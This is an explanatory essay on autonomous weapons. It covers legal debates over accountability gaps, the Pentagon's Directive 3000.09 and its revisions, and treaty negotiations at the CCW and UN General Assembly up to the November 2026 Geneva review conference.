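In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller accepted that companies' claims deserve suspicion. But Heller wrote that the argument requires only that a machine obey the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation, and that the state that wants to use it must prove this. Machines might pass that test soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. Heller promised to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines can't reduce suffering at all. Schwarz and Renic had called trust in the machines "an article of faith", and Heller replied that their "anthropo-optimism" was also an article of faith.

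The charge of idealising soldiers fits Krishnan's line about dying rather than killing much better than it fits Schwarz and Renic. Schwarz and Renic disagree with Heller partly about facts and partly about values. More evidence can't settle the disagreement about values, because if a machine reliably killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, Heller would use it, while a critic who thinks that only humans may decide to kill would still refuse.

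Comparing human and AI error rates could settle the factual part, but the evidence is missing. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asked how anyone could make that comparison without statistics on human targeting errors. Heller pointed to psychological studies and records of how accurately soldiers shoot. But marksmanship doesn't show how often soldiers choose the wrong target. The misidentification estimates don't show this either, because they give the share of civilian deaths caused by misidentification, not the share of targeting decisions that were wrong.

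Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, also thought the comparison was artificial, since most armies plan to combine people and machines. It is then harder to say who is to blame for an error, because it may begin with the person who labelled the training data and end with an officer who approves the result in seconds.

### Who would answer for an unlawful killing

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People usually blame a machine's maker or user for what it does because one of them could have predicted and controlled it. If the machine learns as it operates, it may do things that neither could have predicted, and blaming them seems unjust. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons. He held that armies can't fight justly unless someone is responsible for the deaths they cause. The more a weapon decides for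 itself, the less fair it is to hold its programmer or commander responsible for its actions, and punishing the weapon is pointless because it can't suffer.

"Losing Humanity" turned this into a legal argument by considering whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot could be blamed. An invented case illustrates the argument. A commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy rocket launchers near a town. The weapon has passed its legal review and performed well in years of trials. It then makes a mistake nobody involved had expected, taking farm workers carrying irrigation pipes for a rocket crew and killing six of them.

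A commander who used the robot to kill civilians on purpose would be guilty of a war crime. The treaty that governs the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and Heller notes that customary law sometimes also accepts recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Docherty conceded that a commander could be punished for recklessly deploying the weapon while knowing it might attack civilians unlawfully, but the commander in this case had no such knowledge.

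Prosecutors might then try command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes. They would have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, and that the commander had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch found a problem with each requirement when the subordinate is a robot. A robot has no criminal intent, so it can't commit a crime. The commander may have had no warning, or no way to stop an attack that took a fraction of a second, and couldn't meaningfully punish a machine afterward.

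Heller agrees that command responsibility doesn't apply between a person and a machine, but it does apply between a commander and the people who operate the machine. Prosecutors may not have to name the guilty operator. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Naser Orić case that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a unit under the commander's control. But a commander can be held responsible this way only if one of the operators committed a crime.

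Michael Schmitt argued that people remain responsible even when nobody controls the particular attack. In his view, a programmer who programs a robot to commit war crimes is guilty, and so is a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing. Docherty worried about programmers who mean no harm but can't foresee every situation. A large project also has many programmers, each of whom can blame the others or the operator.

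Heller thinks that having many people involved may make a conviction easier, since only one of them needs to have known about the problem. In Heller's example, a robot kills policemen because it can't tell their uniforms from soldiers'. The officer who launched it didn't know about this flaw, but the programmer had seen it in testing and could be convicted of aiding and abetting. Since the officer is innocent, it isn't obvious whose crime the programmer would have aided, so prosecutors might need a different charge. Heller's argument doesn't help in the case of the farm workers, because nobody knew about the problem there.

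Docherty noted that arms makers don't usually face punishment for how armies use their products, particularly if they disclosed the risk of malfunction. The farm workers' families could try to sue for compensation instead, but *Mind the Gap* finds their chances poor even in the United States, which is unusually friendly to lawsuits. The government is immune from claims over combat, events abroad and policy choices such as which weapons to buy. Contractors share the immunity for combat. They are also protected if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company hid no known danger.

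Even without these immunities, the families would have to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect means the product departed from its design, but courts have rarely if ever applied this concept to software. The deaths alone wouldn't prove such a defect, since a weapon working as designed may lawfully kill some civilians. To prove a design defect, the families would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and a court would have few similar weapons for comparison.

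The same immunities apply to weapons that humans control, however. In Human Rights Watch's own example, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A human crew had decided to fire, but American courts still rejected the families' claims against both the government and the manufacturer of the air-defence system.

International criminal courts try only human beings. Even if they could try a robot, a conviction would not deter it or give victims' families any sense of justice.

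All four candidates therefore escape criminal punishment in this case, as Docherty predicted.

### How much the gap matters

Heller replies that a human gunner who made the same honest mistake would also escape punishment. A soldier who destroys an ambulance genuinely believing it is a tank has committed no war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. The accountability gap is an argument against robots only if they make unpunishable mistakes more often than soldiers do.

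Human Rights Watch had argued that robots are different because a soldier can be punished for a first crime, while a robot could kill repeatedly before any commander was on notice. But this compares a soldier's crime with a robot's malfunction. The farm workers' case should be compared with a soldier's mistake, and Heller is correct about that comparison.

A commander's legal position changes after the first killing. Human Rights Watch asked whether a commander who knows about one robot's error has been warned about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. Courts haven't answered this, but it makes more sense to treat the error as a warning about all of them, because copies of the same software are likely to share its faults. In this respect, a robot's next mistake may be easier to foresee than a soldier's, and a commander who sent out another copy without an investigation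 would look reckless.

Anderson and Waxman argued that criminal trials are just one of many ways to enforce the laws of war. Another is to hold the state responsible, which Human Rights Watch conceded in 2015 would be relatively easy. In the Vincennes case, for example, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. But it admitted no liability, and no member of the crew went to prison.

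Human Rights Watch argued that payment of this kind is not enough. It raised the same objection to a no-fault scheme, like those for vaccine injuries, in which families would only have to prove harm. Criminal punishment deters individuals and acknowledges that someone wronged the victims, while compensation may become another cost of using the weapon. That is a good reason to want trials for crimes, but it is less clear that anyone deserves punishment for an accident nobody could have foreseen.

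Bo objects to using today's wars as the standard for accountability. Courts rarely punish unintended harm to civilians, partly because the law concentrates on deliberate harm and partly because governments lack the will to investigate. Bo sees no reason to accept this as inevitable, and warns that AI could make it worse by spreading each decision among more people. Courts might also blame the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, investigators blamed the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the control.

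As of May 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so nobody knows how courts will rule. Bo expects them to focus less on who intended the harm than on who failed to supervise the machine and which risks they could have foreseen. In the case of the farm workers, investigators would start with the test records, to see whether the weapon had ever mistaken a pipe for a rocket and, if so, who had approved it despite that.

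## Ban or regulate: the Pentagon directive and the treaty talks

Directive 3000.09 set out who had to approve American autonomous weapons and what tests the weapons had to pass. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed it on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published "Losing Humanity". The timing can make the directive look like a reply to the report.

### Which came first

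Less than a week after the directive came out, Mark Gubrud, a physicist in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that the Pentagon's approach seemed "calculated to preempt the main thrust" of *Losing Humanity*.

But the Pentagon had started work long before. Gubrud's longer 2013 essay for ICRAC, *US killer robot policy*, dates the start to the spring of 2011, when the department brought together officers and civilians to develop a policy. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive, as the think tank CNAS notes in introducing *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his annotated edition of the later version. A policy that took 18 months to write can't have been a response to a report published two days earlier. The Pentagon may still have chosen the release date with the report in mind, but Gubrud's only evidence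 for this was the dates.

The argument inside the armed forces was older still. John Canning, a Navy scientist, recalled a meeting in 2003 at which senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected to autonomous weapons because they assumed that robots could not comply with the laws of war. Docherty's main legal argument in 2012 was the same. Canning proposed letting machines attack equipment, including other machines, but normally not people. But in the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted when the directive came out.

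### How the directive works

The directive doesn't define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that commanders and operators must be able to exercise. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. For example, a ship's crew may have no time to approve each shot at an incoming missile, while a drone operator watching a house may have hours. The directive doesn't specify whether one person supervising a dozen weapons would be enough, a question Human Rights Watch raised.

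The rules on approval are more precise. Wittes reproduced them on Lawfare. Three kinds of weapon go through the Pentagon's ordinary procedures:

- Semi-autonomous weapons attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. They may use lethal force, including against people. If one of them is on a drone that loses contact with its operator, it must not select new targets.
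- Supervised autonomous weapons may defend a crewed base or vehicle against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle. They must not select humans as targets. The Phalanx belongs here.
- Autonomous weapons may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

Anything else needs special approval, including a robot that picks out people and shoots them. Under the 2012 text, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to agree, once before formal development and again before fielding. They had to apply a list of requirements, such as realistic tests against enemies who adapt, controls that trained operators can understand, and protection against tampering. In cases of "urgent military operational need", the deputy secretary could waive many of these requirements, but not the legal review.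 The Pentagon had to renew, cancel or recertify the directive within five years, or it would expire on 21 November 2022.

### A moratorium or permission to proceed?

Human Rights Watch called the directive "in effect a moratorium" in its April 2013 review, because it barred fully autonomous weapons from using lethal force for up to ten years unless senior officials made an exception. The directive does not require a human to make decisions to use lethal force, so with senior officials' approval the Pentagon could build a weapon that selects and kills people by itself. Some news reports wrongly said that a human would always make the decision to kill. Human Rights Watch came close to the same mistake when it wrote that the directive recognised a basic requirement for a human "in the loop" in decisions to use lethal force.

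Gubrud called the policy "full speed ahead". A Pentagon spokesman told him the expiry date was routine for such directives and the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". Gubrud thought that by creating a route to approval, the Pentagon had overridden resistance within the armed forces and shown contractors it was serious about the technology. Noel Sharkey pointed to the directive's own list of what might go wrong, which includes coding errors, jamming, cyberattacks and unexpected situations on the battlefield. Developers can't control most of these, and Sharkey thought the list showed "the weakness of the whole enterprise".

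Gubrud's reading fits the text better. Under a moratorium, nobody may proceed until it is lifted, but the directive allowed a programme to seek approval on the first day. The policy could still have worked like a moratorium if officials never approved anything, but outsiders have had little means of checking whether they did. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In July 2026 Tan knew of no report that American forces had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, or of any official statement that they hadn't.

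The review matters only if the weapon counts as autonomous. Gubrud pointed out that the directive treated homing missiles as semi-autonomous, on the assumption that the operator fires them where the sensor will probably find only the intended target. The directive set no limit on the sensor's technology. In the mid-2000s Lockheed Martin had worked on small missiles that would fly to an area and search for tanks, rocket launchers or people to attack, and Gubrud couldn't tell which category they would belong to.

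Tan describes a similar problem that remained in 2026. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous because a human selected a specific group of targets. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for tanks that might have belonged to the formation, they are doing much of the selecting themselves, and the directive is unclear about whether that is allowed.

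### Whether a ban could work

Anderson and Waxman thought that any treaty would face this problem of definition. They argued that autonomy grows by small steps. An aircraft may first be built to land itself, then to avoid missiles, and then to fire back because a distant pilot would react too slowly. Each step seems reasonable, and no one ever decides to build a killer robot. The technology is also largely the same as in civilian machines. Software that helps a car avoid pedestrians, for example, could help a weapon find them. Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to develop its own standards for testing and using such weapons, share those standards with allies and let them spread.

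The small steps make it hard to draw a line, but the Pentagon drew one between targets that a person has selected and targets that the machine selects. The distinction is unclear in some cases, such as the scattered tanks, but it settles many others. Existing laws of war also rely on imprecise words such as "excessive". In 2013 Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the right level of human judgement was difficult to define at that stage, and a treaty would need a definition at least as much as the Pentagon did.

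Malinowski, like Goose, answered with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. It is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and it prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing such weapons, and a Chinese company had begun to advertise one. Lasers were already common in civilian life, and armies used them to measure distances and guide bombs. The protocol did not prohibit those uses, so it is good evidence that states can ban a weapon early without banning the technology behind it. Human Rights Watch likewise explained that its proposed ban would not cover autonomous robotics in general.

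The precedent of blinding lasers is weaker evidence that major powers would give up autonomy. Armies can manage without a laser that only blinds soldiers, but autonomy could be useful in almost any weapon, particularly when an enemy jams radio links. Autonomy is also harder to inspect. A drone that needs an operator's permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and Gubrud thought that turning the first into the second might take only a trivial change. A government that complied with a ban would therefore have difficulty knowing whether its rivals were complying too.

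That problem affects voluntary standards too. Malinowski doubted that America's rivals would share its norms for using these weapons carefully, and Human Rights Watch feared that the Pentagon would abandon its restraint if other countries deployed such weapons. But American standards could make American weapons safer even if no rival copied them, and they don't require a treaty, which may never be agreed. A treaty would offer more protection if the main military powers joined, but much less if they stayed out.

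### From the campaign to the United Nations

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as its coordinator. That month, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, published a report for the Human Rights Council. Heyns shared many of Docherty's concerns but called for a pause rather than an immediate permanent ban. He asked every state to stop testing, producing, acquiring and using lethal autonomous robots until countries had agreed on an international framework. Unlike the directive, this would have been a real moratorium, with no routes to approval.

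In November 2013 the members of the CCW agreed to discuss the subject, and expert talks began in Geneva in May 2014. In 2016 they created a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The forum appealed to the campaign because the CCW had produced the ban on blinding lasers. But its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In February 2023 the International Human Rights Clinic named ten countries that were investing heavily in military AI and had consistently resisted a new binding treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom.

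Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, while Russia and India voted against. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect states' views but did not open treaty negotiations. Secretary-General António Guterres had called that July for a binding treaty by 2026.

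In May 2025 states met in New York for two days of consultations under the Assembly. Countries outside the CCW could take part, and the discussion could cover ethics, human rights and policing as well as the laws of war. The meeting had no power to negotiate. That November, the United States joined Russia in voting against a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

### What Human Rights Watch wants now

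By 2020, Human Rights Watch had expanded its call for a ban into a call for a treaty that would oblige states to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, prohibit weapons that by their nature lack such control, and regulate other autonomous weapons. "A Hazard to Human Rights", its 2025 report, also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended a similar combination in 2021, with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and limits on where, for how long and against what kinds of target armies could use the rest.

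This change removes much of the confusion over the Phalanx, which can now count as an autonomous weapon and remain legal, subject to rules. The same might be true of Michael Schmitt's example of a machine that hunts tanks in an empty desert.

Human Rights Watch has therefore moved some way towards critics who wanted limits on the weapons' use. It still disagrees sharply with Schmitt about attacks on people, because his approach would allow a robot to attack soldiers if it could do so lawfully. Tan considers its new standard, "meaningful human control", as ambiguous as the Pentagon's wording.

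### The directive since 2023

The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, two months after the original expiry date. An official described the new version as "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new version did not radically change the policy, but thought it was an inadequate response to the risks. The clinic warned that the new version could make autonomous weapons easier to develop.

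Michael Horowitz, by then the Pentagon official in charge of the update, told reporters that the update "doesn't change the approval requirements", Breaking Defense reported. A new working group would advise the senior officials who made the decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the department's lawyers, weapons testers and AI office among its members. The new text also exempted supervised weapons from the special review when they defended drones and uncrewed ships against other machines.

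A larger dispute began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon retaliated in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented.

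On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but it also requires reliable systems and accountable commanders. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a hasty rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

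In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This repeats the 2012 misreading of the directive, and critics could reasonably ask the Pentagon to put the assurance in writing. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he suggested that Congress write the human role into law.

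The Senate Armed Services Committee had already finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. The draft also spelled out some of what human judgement requires, including a way for operators to intervene, enough information for them to monitor the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. The committee did not want to prevent such weapons, though, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If the bill passed, a defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by signing a new directive. Liang thought the bill's path through Congress was uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

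### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's members held their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account and openly favours a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed alternatives to every important word, such as replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

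The majority kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal no longer promised a binding treaty, only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected, and by half past three both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which left its legal status open. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the talks will continue until 2028.

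Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible. The account is clearest about Russia, whose delegation refused the crucial words on the last night and reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States helped weaken the text earlier in the week, as it had the expert group's report in September. Either country can still veto a binding result in 2028.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now negotiate it outside the CCW. Campaigners and willing governments did this in 1997, after the CCW had failed to ban landmines, and again in 2008 for cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Most countries did join the landmine treaty, and it made the weapon much less acceptable, but states that feel threatened by a country outside the treaty now find it harder to remain members. Finland, Poland and the three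 Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave, citing the danger from Russia.
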